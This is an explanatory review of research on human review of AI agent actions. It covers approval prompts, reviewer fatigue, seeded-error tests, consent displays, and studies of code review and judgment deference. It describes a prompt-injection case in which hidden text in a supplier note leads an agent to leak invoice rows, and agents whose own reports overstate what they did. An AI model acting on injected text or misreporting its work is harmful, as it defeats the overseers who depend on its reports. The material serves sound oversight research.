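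In the survey, 76.6% of respondents said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain greater privileges. Interviewees also cared whether they could undo an action, and Salerno and colleagues propose telling users in the prompt whether they can and how to recover. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command, so either they were less careful than the survey respondents or people are less careful than they think.

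People without a software background did much better in another study. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked participants to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as posting publicly about the trip or buying a lounge pass. Participants who approved every action individually blocked 59.6% of the overreach. The descriptions were in plain language, the session lasted minutes, and more than a third of the requests should have been refused. Any of these could explain much of the gap from Anthropic's 13.6%. Catch rates evidently depend on the task and prompt, so Anthropic's figure shouldn't be assumed to hold in other settings.

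Anthropic was also studying its own product, and the result supported a change it was about to make. The company chose the dangerous commands and hasn't published the full list or the sessions. The result may still be right, but different commands could have produced a different gap, as the much weaker performance in Yang and colleagues' tests illustrates.

The experiment tested only one form of human approval, a prompt to allow or refuse an action. The testers did not have to write a reason, consider another option or wait before answering. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) separately tested changes to what the prompt shows, with 80 volunteers. Anthropic's experiment showed that the ordinary prompt performs badly, but it did not measure how much a better one would help.

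Anthropic still advises human review of high-stakes production changes, and *Choose a permission mode*, in its current documentation, recommends manual approval for sensitive work and unfamiliar code. This advice assumes that someone reviewing a few important changes to their own system will do better than a paid tester on the fiftieth prompt. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it. A team can also use auto mode and still require approval for a particular tool, by writing a rule that Claude Code must always ask before using it.

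### Attention as a limited budget

If reviewers tire, each unnecessary prompt has a hidden cost, because it makes them a little less likely to catch the next dangerous action. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, turns this idea into a simple model. The reviewer has a capacity *C*, the number of requests they can handle before their attention declines. After *n* requests, their probability of catching a dangerous action is

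*r*(*n*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*)).

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches everything in the first 25 requests. The probability of a catch falls to 50% by the 50th request and stays at 20% from the 65th onwards.

Turan applied the model to 125 agent actions that a language model had scored for risk, many of them chosen to be hard to judge. If the software sends too few actions to the reviewer, dangerous ones run without review, but if it sends too many, the reviewer is worn out by the time some of the dangerous ones arrive. With a capacity of 25, the best policy was to send 64% of the actions for review, which let 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when every action was sent. With a capacity of 50, the best policy was to send 72%.

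The reviewer in this model is hypothetical. Turan chose the numbers in the formula and says the result follows from the assumption of fatigue. Anthropic's experiment roughly checks that assumption. The decline over a session fits the model, but the starting point does not. Fresh testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands, while Turan's reviewer catches them all when fresh.

If every tester had been as alert as those early in their sessions, the overall catch rate would have risen only from 13.6% to about 17%. Most of the misses therefore had some cause other than a long run of earlier prompts. The testers may not have understood the commands, may have trusted the agent, or may not have cared. Cutting the number of prompts would do little about any of these.

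Fewer prompts can still be worthwhile when the requests left out are very unlikely to be harmful. If the catch rate falls in a straight line from 17% to 5% over 50 prompts, each prompt lowers it by about 0.24 percentage points. For a fresh reviewer with 50 more prompts to come, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being harmful, one extra prompt reduces expected later catches by 50 × 0.001 × 0.0024, or about 0.00012. It also adds expected catches equal to 0.17 multiplied by the probability that the extra action is harmful. The loss and gain are equal when that probability is about one in 1,400. Under these assumptions, the software should ask about riskier actions but not safer ones. The calculation counts all harms as equal, but irreversible harm is worse, so an irreversible action would justify a prompt at a much lower probability.

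In Yan's study, people who received fewer prompts did not review them any better, which gives some reason to doubt that reviewers use the saved attention well. In one group, a model approved eight of the harmless actions and sent the other ten actions to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. These participants blocked 53.9% of the overreach, slightly less than the 59.6% blocked by those who answered all 18 prompts. A third group wrote standing rules in advance, received 10.9 prompts on average, and blocked only about 40%. However, an 18-action session may be too short for fatigue to matter.

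### Automating the review or supporting the reviewer

Anthropic responded to its results by automating routine review. The strongest argument for this is that most people weren't doing the reviewing anyway. A classifier doesn't get tired, and it frees people from the task. In August, the software developer Simon Willison accepted that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but pointed out that it would still have let 11% of the harmful commands through. Anthropic's own engineers had earlier called the classifier "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully. In October, the company announced that it would extend auto mode to new sessions in most Claude apps on several of its plans, although the published results concern only Claude Code.

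Mitchell and colleagues draw a different lesson from the same kind of failure. They argue that current agents prevent people from reviewing well and then make them worse at it. In their words, "oversight degrades the overseer". A user must pursue their own goal while checking plans, commands and explanations that arrive faster than they can read them. As the agent takes over more of the work, the user gets less practice at it and loses track of the details. When a rare failure occurs, the user needs the skills that have faded. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this pattern in 1983 as an irony of automation.

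Mitchell and colleagues add that the decline could reinforce itself, though they give no evidence that this has happened in a deployed agent. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems on users' approval. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour confident summaries and simplified plans, which make careless approval even easier.

Mitchell and colleagues propose redesigning the work around the reviewer. The software could have reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's proposal, group related actions into one review, and prompt them at important moments to state what assumption their approval rests on. Employers could rotate reviewers between tasks, enforce breaks, and have people regularly do the work without AI. Mitchell and colleagues also want employers to separate the reviewer from anyone who benefits when the action goes ahead, and to drop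 productivity targets that put careful readers at a disadvantage. These measures would address indifference and lack of skill as well as fatigue, which matters because even fresh testers did so badly.

The proposals are largely untested on AI agents. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper that draws much of its support from aviation, medicine and writing with chatbots. Some of the measures would be expensive. Early evidence also suggests that users dislike designs that make them rely less on AI, and they may turn such designs off, as they did with ordinary prompts. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions the user must authorise as they unfold, and that agents are improving too quickly for people to catch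 up.

The two responses partly overlap, since Mitchell and colleagues recommend automated checks for matters that don't need human judgment, and Anthropic keeps a role for people in high-stakes changes. They differ over what happens to a reviewer who stops seeing routine actions. The attention-budget view is that the reviewer will be fresh for the few decisions that matter, while Bainbridge's view is that they will be out of practice and no longer know the system well. Both could be true, since attention recovers after a rest while skill fades over months. Anthropic's experiment covered only single sessions, so it could detect tiredness but not the loss of skill.

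### Seeded errors as a continuing test

An organisation can repeat Anthropic's experiment on its own reviewers. It would occasionally replace the text of a real request with a harmful one, record the answer, and then show the real request. Mitchell and colleagues recommend such seeded errors, which they call canaries, and suggest that a reviewer who misses one should take a break, change tasks or be retrained. Unlike Anthropic's testers, these reviewers would have a stake in the code and know the system. The organisation could also compare answers to early and late prompts, and use the results to replace the invented numbers in Turan's formula.

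Airports have tested baggage screeners in a similar way for years. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes systems that project stored images of guns, knives or bombs onto X-rays of real bags. Many countries require these systems, and airports use the results to identify screeners who miss too much. Some of the images look unrealistic, which could make the test less useful. Similarly, if the commands planted to test a coding agent's reviewers looked too out of place, the reviewers could learn to recognise only the tests.

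Seeded errors may also keep reviewers alert, because people tend to miss things that rarely appear. In a laboratory version of baggage screening described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, people missed targets four times as often when they appeared in 1% of images as when they appeared in half. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including slower responses and searching in pairs, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and those also produced more false alarms. The breast-screening experiment found that inserting known cases did not improve detection over having two people read each image. Searching pictures is a different task from reading a command, but this research suggests that seeded errors are more likely to be useful for measuring reviewers than for improving them.

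A monthly score based on ten seeded errors is a poor measure of one reviewer's catch rate. A reviewer who catches half of such errors on average will catch anywhere from three to seven of the ten in about nine months out of ten. Combining the results of ten reviewers would give a useful figure for the team. If only one real request that month is harmful, ten of the eleven harmful requests a reviewer sees are tests. Reviewers could come to assume that anything alarming is a test, so they need to know that a rejection always counts and that approving a suspected test is never safe.

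Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance that managers could use to judge staff. Reviewers who fear a bad score might reject anything unfamiliar, so an employer who runs such a test should also track how often they reject actions they should have approved.

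## Three experiments on what the reviewer is shown

Anthropic's testers caught only 13.6% of the dangerous commands, but they all saw the same ordinary prompt. Three other experiments from 2026 varied what people could see when they judged an agent's work. The first compared four versions of an approval prompt, the second compared displays of a web agent's steps, and the third compared code that failed its tests with code that was wrong but passed them. Only the first involved an approval gate. In the other two, people mostly judged finished work, so the results apply less directly to approval.

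### When the harm lies in an earlier step

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* examines a kind of mistake that an ordinary approval prompt can't reveal. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor only the summary totals. Hidden text in a supplier's note misleads the agent into copying the full invoice rows into a report file. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has allowed the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file has an ordinary name. A reviewer could check every part of the request and find nothing wrong, because the problem is what the agent put in the file several steps earlier.

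The researchers call this a cumulative violation. A local violation, such as a transfer to a forbidden recipient, is visible in the request itself. Waghmare and Sufi's broadest rule would probably have paused the request to the auditor, but a pause doesn't help if the reviewer sees only a familiar recipient and an ordinary file name.

To give reviewers the missing context, the researchers built a display called the Cumulative Consent Ledger. It shows the user's original restriction word for word and, below that, the exact tool, file and recipient next to a history of the file. A short statement just above the approve and reject buttons describes the combined effect. In this case, the attachment contains material built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. This isn't labeled a violation, so the reviewer has to compare the statement with the restriction, and can open the recorded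 events behind it.

Separate software supplies these facts. It records the agent's tool calls and their effects, and does not use the agent's description of its work. Whenever the agent writes a file, the software gives that file the combined history of everything that went into it. This history may include a source whose contents the agent never copied, but the method avoids silently losing one. A legitimate summary also comes from the raw rows, so the software has to take into account how the agent produced the file as well as where the data came from.

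### More information and better organisation

The researchers tested the ledger on 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. Each volunteer used one of four displays to judge 12 proposals, six of them harmful, which gave 240 decisions per display. The conventional prompt gave a short description of the action. A fuller prompt added the exact arguments of the tool call. The log added the user's original instructions and everything the agent had done, in chronological order. The ledger contained the same facts as the log, reorganised around the effect of the action.

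| Display | Harmful proposals approved | Harmless proposals approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Prompt with exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The catch rate rose from 45.0% with the conventional prompt to 75.8% with the ledger, and the false rejection rate rose from 8.3% to 14.2%.

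Most of the improvement came from showing reviewers more information. The full log cut harmful approvals by 22.5 percentage points compared with the conventional prompt. The paper gives no confidence interval for this difference, but with groups of this size the margin of error would be roughly 12 points either way, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

The benefit of better organisation is much less certain. Volunteers approved 39 of 120 harmful proposals with the log and 29 of 120 with the ledger. After adjusting for differences between tasks and between people, the researchers estimate that the ledger reduced harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so it includes no effect. If the true reduction is about eight points, a study would need roughly four times as many decisions to have a good chance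 of detecting it. The evidence that the ledger saves time is a little stronger, with an estimated saving of 5.4 seconds per decision and an interval from 0.1 to 11.0.

The ledger also failed to help with some of the cases it was designed for. When the harm depended on several linked steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 harmful proposals with each display. The researchers suggest that a single statement may be too compressed when data has passed through several files.

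Having more to read raised the volunteers' average workload rating, on a standard questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, from 27 with the conventional prompt to 44 with the log and 43 with the ledger. Each decision also took 17 seconds longer with the ledger than with the conventional prompt, which would add about 14 minutes over 50 requests. Each volunteer made only 12 decisions, so the study can't show whether people would keep reading throughout a long session.

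Real requests are also much less likely to be harmful than the ones in this study. If 10 proposals in 10,000 were harmful and the measured rates still applied, switching from the conventional prompt to the ledger would stop about three more harmful actions and block about 580 more harmless ones. The catch rate and the false rejection rate would presumably both fall when harm is so rare, but the study can't show by how much.

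Volunteers saw only correct statements. The researchers tested the recording software separately, without reviewers, on 120 harmful actions and 120 harmless ones. It detected 107 of the harmful actions, missed seven, and returned no verdict on the other six. It raised false alarms on five of the harmless ones. Automation bias could lead reviewers to approve the harmful actions the software missed. The researchers say the next study should show people wrong or incomplete statements and measure how many they catch.

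### Reviewing a web agent's steps

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research agent that browses the web, runs code and handles files. The agent lists its steps as it works, with summaries and screenshots, in a record the researchers call a trace. The work also included a display that repeated the agent's mistakes. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who had some familiarity with agents.

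In the opening study, participants ran three tasks at once and checked the results. The results were wrong in one of nine completed attempts to order a pizza, five of ten to list tuna appetisers from a recipe site, and ten of twelve to work out the savings from annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated one. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the trace, which listed three items as added to the cart when the cart contained two.

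Participants found the trace long and repetitive. Many looked mainly at the final answer and examined the steps only if something seemed odd. This saves time but misses wrong answers that look normal, such as an incorrect but plausible price.

The researchers then tried three shorter displays, which they made by hand: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a written summary with links to screenshots, and a "specification" that listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants caught the wrong answer in 9 of 23 judgments (39%) with the flowchart, 12 (52%) with the summary and 15 (65%) with the specification. The ranking is tentative because there were few judgments and each display came with different tasks. The specification also took the longest to use.

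When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent had gone about the task sensibly. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable". People who judge an answer this way can notice when an agent takes a strange route, but not when it visits the right page and misreads it. The flowchart may have encouraged the mistake by drawing attention to the order of the steps rather than to what the agent did at each one.

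For the final study, the researchers combined the specification with the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and clicking on it led to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers were wrong.

Accuracy rose only from 72.9% to 77.1%, or from 35 to 37 correct judgments out of 48. Working back from the published averages shows where the two extra correct judgments came from.

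| | Ordinary trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when catching a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Confidence when missing a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new display did not raise the catch rate. Both extra correct judgments came from fewer rejections of correct answers. Participants caught errors about 40 seconds faster, although the interval for this effect includes zero. They also became more confident in wrong answers they had accepted, and the interval for that effect only just excludes zero. With the new display, participants were on average more confident when they missed an error than when they caught one.

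The green ticks may help to explain this. The researchers based them on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly believed it had met still got a tick. They suspect that the ticks raised people's confidence. The ledger relied on a record of the agent's actions that the agent had not written, and volunteers' confidence matched their accuracy better with the ledger than with the log. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between how sure people said they were and whether they were right, fell from 0.164 with the log to 0.143 with the ledger (lower is better). The two experiments differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't show that the source of the information made the difference.

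Participants could also browse the web, and many did the task themselves. This may have hidden a benefit of the new display, since people who look up the answer don't need much help from the interface. Several participants said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life. When participants checked the agent's work, they often chose the parts that were easiest to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed mistakes elsewhere.

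### Code that passes its tests

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) recorded in detail which checks people made while completing six short tasks with a coding agent. The 36 participants had at least basic skill in Python programming. In two tasks the agent's code was correct. In two it failed automated tests, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the other two it had a silent defect: it was wrong but passed the tests. The instructions warned participants that the tests covered only basic functionality.

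Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). Dissanayake and colleagues report that participants readily identified the visible failures, but give no rate. The comparison is also uneven because participants could not submit their work until it passed the tests. A failed test therefore forced them to act, so the result doesn't show how often they would heed a warning they could dismiss.

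Participants failed to fix 43 silent defects, and for 34 of these they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. A rule that sent approvals to a second reviewer when the first reviewer's confidence was three or below would have flagged only the other nine. People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.1 for defects they fixed and 3.5 for those they didn't. These ratings were useful mainly when compared with the same person's usual rating, since some people call any amount of checking thorough.

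Almost everyone did some checking of their own. The researchers traced how far it got in each task.

| Stage reached | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did any checking beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could expose the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes, such as reading the code directly.

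One task asked for a program to add up each member's charges and subtract refunds. The defective version ignored refunds. Many people's usual checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work, might not have exposed this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the total should be zero. Nine of 12 participants fixed this defect. Another task asked for a program to merge overlapping class times, and the defective version also merged classes that ran back to back. Only one of 12 participants fixed that defect. Because results varied so much between defects, the 39% average depends heavily on which ones the researchers chose.

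The largest share of failures occurred before participants had any evidence to interpret. In 23 tasks, their extra checks addressed nothing specific to the task. When a check produced evidence that could expose the defect, they recognised the defect in 30 of 35 tasks. Reviewers may therefore need more help deciding what to check than understanding the results. Some participants asked the agent to choose the checks. This can work, but an agent that has misunderstood a requirement may write a test with the same misunderstanding.

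Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. The less experienced participants weren't correspondingly less confident. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) found a similar pattern among 20 professionals who took a company's data-science hiring test with an agent's help. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, but finished less. Both studies suggest choosing reviewers for their knowledge of the subject rather than their experience with agents.

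A recent failure may make people more alert, but only briefly. When a silent defect came immediately after a visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 tasks. When one correct task came between the two, they fixed it in 1 of 11. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive. If the result holds up, reviewers at approval gates will usually have lost this alertness before the next harmful request, because they will see many harmless ones in between.

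Feedback might have a longer effect. Halfway through, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had done. The share of silent defects fixed then rose from 10 of 36 to 18 of 35. Participants were no more likely to do extra checks, but more of those checks led them to recognise the defect. Seeding errors and then giving feedback might therefore improve reviewers' performance as well as measure it. However, everyone received the feedback, so practice on the first three tasks could also explain the improvement. Participants' confidence hardly changed, even though many had just learned that they had missed something.

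### What reviewers treat as evidence

In all three experiments, people did better when they had specific evidence that something was wrong. The full log showed where the file's contents had come from, and a test with equal charges and refunds gave a total that should have been zero but wasn't. Without such evidence, people often relied on signs that the agent had worked properly, such as sensible steps or passed tests. Those signs are weak evidence, because an agent that makes one small mistake usually produces them too.

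This affects what an approval request should contain. If an agent proposes to delete every customer account with no login for three years, a clear explanation of how it chose the accounts would make the process look reasonable. The software would be more useful if it checked the list against the billing records and reported that 300 of the "inactive" customers paid an invoice last month. A reviewer could see the problem without much expertise or patience.

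One objection is that software able to detect a wrong action could block it without involving a person. The ledger's researchers tested this by letting their recording software block actions. In 120 runs with an attack, the number of harmful effects fell from 52 to 6 with one agent and from 58 to 7 with another, so automatic blocking prevented most of the harm without a reviewer. Each agent also completed four fewer of 120 harmless runs. Both agents used small models, well behind current ones, and the attacks followed fixed templates, so the exact figures may not carry over.

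The software relied on knowing what the user had forbidden. Without the user's restriction, it detected 30 of 80 cumulative violations instead of 69, and its false alarms rose from 5 to 15 out of 120. This agrees with Yang and colleagues' finding that automated permission checks work much better when the user states the limits of a task.

People would then be most useful in cases the software can't decide. The researchers had it return "unknown" when its record was incomplete. When parts of the record were missing and every unknown action was blocked, the agent completed only 76.7% of harmless runs. They suggest sending unknown cases to a reviewer and stating what is missing. That seems sensible, but it gives people the kind of case they handle worst, one where nothing visibly contradicts the agent. No results for such cases are reported from the experiment with volunteers, so it is unclear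 whether a notice about missing evidence would prompt people to investigate or they would click past it.

### Earlier experiments on people working with AI

These results fit an older body of research. A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found that teams of people and AI performed worse on average than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, but better than people working without AI. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues overstate this finding when they cite the review as showing that such teams perform worse on average than either alone.

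The averages also hid a difference that matters for choosing reviewers. People and the AI together tended to do better than either alone when the people were better at the task, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This is likely because someone who is good at a task can also tell when to overrule the AI. Advanced programmers were also better at finding silent defects, which is consistent with this explanation.

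The meta-analysis covers experiments published from 2020 to 2023, before current AI agents existed. In many of them, an AI offered a prediction or classification, and the person could often replace a right suggestion with a wrong one. A reviewer who can only approve or reject can do less damage, because they can block useful work but can't turn a harmless proposal into a harmful one. The finding applies more directly to a reviewer who can edit the agent's action or overrule an automated block.

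### Judgment calls with no right answer

Some decisions can't be tested against a correct answer. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes a trial in which 50 professional analysts used Claude Code to evaluate an advice programme for a fictional farming cooperative. Each analyst had to make four decisions about the method, each with two defensible options, and then recommend whether to expand or end the programme. For example, they could measure crop yield per hectare or relative to spending (Turner, *AI advice and expert judgment*, 2026).

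For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had to argue for that option honestly, and the analysts did not know about the coin flip. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin report in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* that analysts chose the agent's option in 86% of the decisions about method, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

This measures deference, and the trial can't provide a catch rate because neither option was wrong. The closest thing to an error was when analysts recommended a policy that conflicted with their own estimate of the programme's effect. The agent's preference raised how often they did this by 23 percentage points, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.11).

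The analysts' explanations hid much of this influence. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial, reports that analysts who always followed the agent were as confident in their recommendation as the others. A reviewer can evidently give a fluent, sincere reason for a decision that mostly came from the agent.

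Many analysts may have had no prior opinion. According to KIberblick, in 77% of the decisions the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position, and in 39% the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. But when the agent disagreed with a position the analyst had already taken, the analyst switched 60% of the time.

The trial probably shows more influence than an ordinary agent would have, because the researchers told this one to take a side. The analysts knew the statistical methods but were new to the subject, and almost a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. But ordinary agents aren't neutral either. Without an assigned preference, the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs.

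Following the agent may also have been a reasonable choice. *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a report on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, says that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time also fell from 90 minutes to 65. If those figures are right, the agent prevented many technical mistakes while influencing judgment calls, and a reviewer who looked only for mistakes would miss that influence. Herdagdelen and colleagues propose that agents ask for the person's view before giving their own, or make the best case for each option, but the trial tested neither change.

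## Requiring a written reason: evidence from prescribing and automated advice

Most analysts in Anthropic's trial repeated the agent's arguments when they explained their choices. Requiring a written reason might still prevent mistakes, if only because it makes careless approval more work. None of the experiments on AI agents described so far tested this, so the evidence has to come from other fields, and the best of it concerns doctors prescribing antibiotics.

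### The antibiotic trial

In 2016, Meeker and colleagues published a randomised trial in the medical journal JAMA. It covered flu, acute bronchitis and nonspecific respiratory infections such as colds, for which guidelines advise against antibiotics. The researchers tested three interventions for 18 months with 248 clinicians at 47 primary care practices in Boston and Los Angeles.

The first, "suggested alternatives", displayed other treatments when a clinician began to order an antibiotic for one of these illnesses. The second, "accountable justification", prompted the clinician to type a reason, which then appeared in the patient's record. A clinician who left the box empty could still prescribe the drug, but the record showed that they had given no justification. The third, "peer comparison", was a monthly email comparing each clinician's rate of unnecessary prescribing with those of the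 best performers.

The researchers randomly assigned each practice to receive none, one, two or all three of these, so they could estimate the effect of each separately. All clinicians, including those in the control group, received education about the guidelines. The table shows how often clinicians prescribed an antibiotic at visits where guidelines advised against it.

| Group | At the start | After 18 months | Extra fall compared with control (95% interval) |
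|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 24.1% | 13.1% | |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | 5.0 points (−0.1 to 7.8) |
| Accountable justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | 7.0 points (2.9 to 9.1) |
| Peer comparison | 19.9% | 3.7% | 5.2 points (1.6 to 6.9) |

If prescribing in the justification group had fallen by the same 11 percentage points as in the control group, it would have ended at about 12.2%. It ended at 5.2%, so asking for a reason seems to have prevented more than half of the unnecessary prescriptions that doctors would otherwise have written. This is the trial's closest equivalent to a catch rate, although it includes prescriptions that doctors never started to write. The table has no equivalent of a false rejection rate because it covers only visits where an antibiotic was the wrong choice.

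The large fall in the control group shows why a comparison was necessary. In an earlier pilot of the same three interventions, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, the antibiotic prescribing rate for these illnesses dropped from 24.7% to 5.2% in a year, but the researchers could not link the drop to any one of them. Without a control group, a company that saw fewer bad approvals after requiring written reasons could easily credit the requirement for a change that had another cause.

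### After the prompts stopped

The researchers tracked prescribing for a year after the interventions ended. CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship* reports that unnecessary prescribing rose from 6.1% to 10.2% in the justification group and continued to fall in the control group, from 14.2% to 11.8%. (These figures come from a separate analysis, so the starting rates differ slightly from those in the table.) The gap between the two groups shrank from 8.1 percentage points to 1.6 and was no longer statistically significant. Only the peer comparison group, whose rate rose from 4.8% to 6.3%, still had a significantly lower rate than the control group.

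The researchers suggest that doctors quickly noticed when the prompts disappeared, whereas the emails may have made careful prescribing part of the doctors' professional self-image. One of the researchers, Jason Doctor, recommends leaving such prompts in place because they cost little, according to Healio's *Durable change in antibiotic prescribing requires long-term interventions* (2017). An approval gate would normally keep the requirement in place, so the relapse is not a serious objection to written reasons there. But it does suggest that a few months of writing reasons won't make reviewers careful after the requirement ends.

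### How far the trial applies to AI approval

Prescribing alerts that request a written reason fairly closely resemble an approval gate. A prescriber is about to authorise a drug that nobody can take back once the patient has swallowed it. The software interrupts, leaves the prescriber free to go ahead, and prompts for a reason that colleagues will be able to read.

One difference between prescribing and approving AI actions is what the person already knows. The trial's protocol, *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, starts from the premise that doctors prescribe unnecessary antibiotics even though they know the guidelines. A doctor who has to write "patient has a cold" next to an antibiotic order knows it looks like a poor reason. A reviewer who doesn't understand a shell command lacks the knowledge to judge their reason for approving it, and having to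 write one down doesn't supply that knowledge.

The antibiotic prompt was also nearly always warranted, because it appeared when the guidelines already made the prescription inappropriate for the diagnosis. An approval gate pauses actions because they belong to a risky type, and most of them are harmless. Reviewers who had to give written reasons would therefore spend most of their time explaining why they approved harmless actions.

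The result has not held up everywhere, even in medicine. Kraemer, Althouse and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Different Interventions to Help Primary Care Clinicians Avoid Unsafe Opioid*, tested the same two interventions, written justification and peer comparison, on opioid prescriptions for 22,616 patients with acute pain. Clinicians prescribed an opioid to 4.2% of patients in the control group and 3.6% in the group that had to write a reason. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.74, with a 95% interval from 0.46 to 1.18, which is consistent with anything from roughly halving the odds to raising them by 18%. Peer comparison did reduce prescribing (odds ratio 0.60, 95% interval 0.38 to 0.96).

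This trial had less chance of finding an effect. The researchers had expected a prescribing rate of around 20%, but the actual rate was 3.1%, and the control group also saw a guideline whenever they ordered an opioid. Hospital committees had asked the researchers not to flag missing justifications in the record, so the record didn't show when a doctor had left one out. If the antibiotic prompt worked because doctors feared a small embarrassment, they had much less reason to fear it with the opioid prompt.

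The timing of the prompt may matter too. Across all groups, clinicians who saw the guideline went ahead with the opioid in 394 of 447 cases, and only 13 opened the list of other treatments. Kraemer and colleagues suspect that the clinicians had decided before entering the order. A reviewer at an approval gate hasn't proposed the action and may not have formed a view yet, so a request for a reason could come early enough to influence the decision.

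### What doctors write when alerts are constant

Hospital software has prompted doctors for reasons on a much larger scale. It shows an alert when a doctor orders a drug that may interact with another, duplicate it or trigger an allergy. In many systems, the doctor can override the alert by giving a reason.

Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, examined 4.4 million medication-related alerts at two hospitals in Riyadh. Doctors overrode 95.2% of them. The software offered a menu of reasons and then a box for free text. In 43% of overrides the doctor chose "physician approved override", which only restates that a physician overrode the alert, and in another 38% the doctor chose the option for giving no reason. Doctors typed something in 13,461 cases, fewer than one in 200. Of these entries,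 68% were nonsense such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh".

More recent figures are no better. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* reports 101,492 drug allergy alerts in 2023, of which clinicians overrode 98.9%. They overrode alerts about life-threatening reactions almost as often (98.5%). Three stock reasons accounted for 87% of the overrides, and the most common was "Interaction noted, will take precautions". The software produced an average of 11 alerts per patient.

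Neither a high override rate nor a high approval rate proves that people are deciding carelessly. Two pharmacists checked 307 of the Riyadh overrides and judged 79% appropriate, but only 16 of 37 for alerts about newly recorded allergies. The 79% doesn't estimate the share for all the overrides, because the sample contained similar numbers of most types of alert, whereas duplicate-drug warnings made up 80% of the real total. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found that the appropriate share ranged from 29% to 100%. For alerts about interactions between drugs, it ranged from 0% to 95%.

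The most common reasons in that review were "will monitor" and "patients have tolerated before". Software could check past tolerance against the patient's record as soon as the doctor enters the reason, but someone would have to look later to see whether the doctor monitored the patient. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs*, "will monitor as recommended" was the reason for 44% of 496 overrides, and the researchers judged 158 of the 496 inappropriate. An approval gate could also separate reasons that software can check immediately from those that someone must check later. If a reviewer writes that last night's backup is complete, the software can confirm it before the deletion runs.

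People sometimes pass responsibility to someone else in their written reasons. In six of the 18 free-text comments in that study, the doctor wrote that another provider had recommended the drug. Deferring to another physician was also a common theme among 98 comments on blood pressure alerts in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*. A reviewer of an AI agent can do this even more easily, by writing that the agent had checked.

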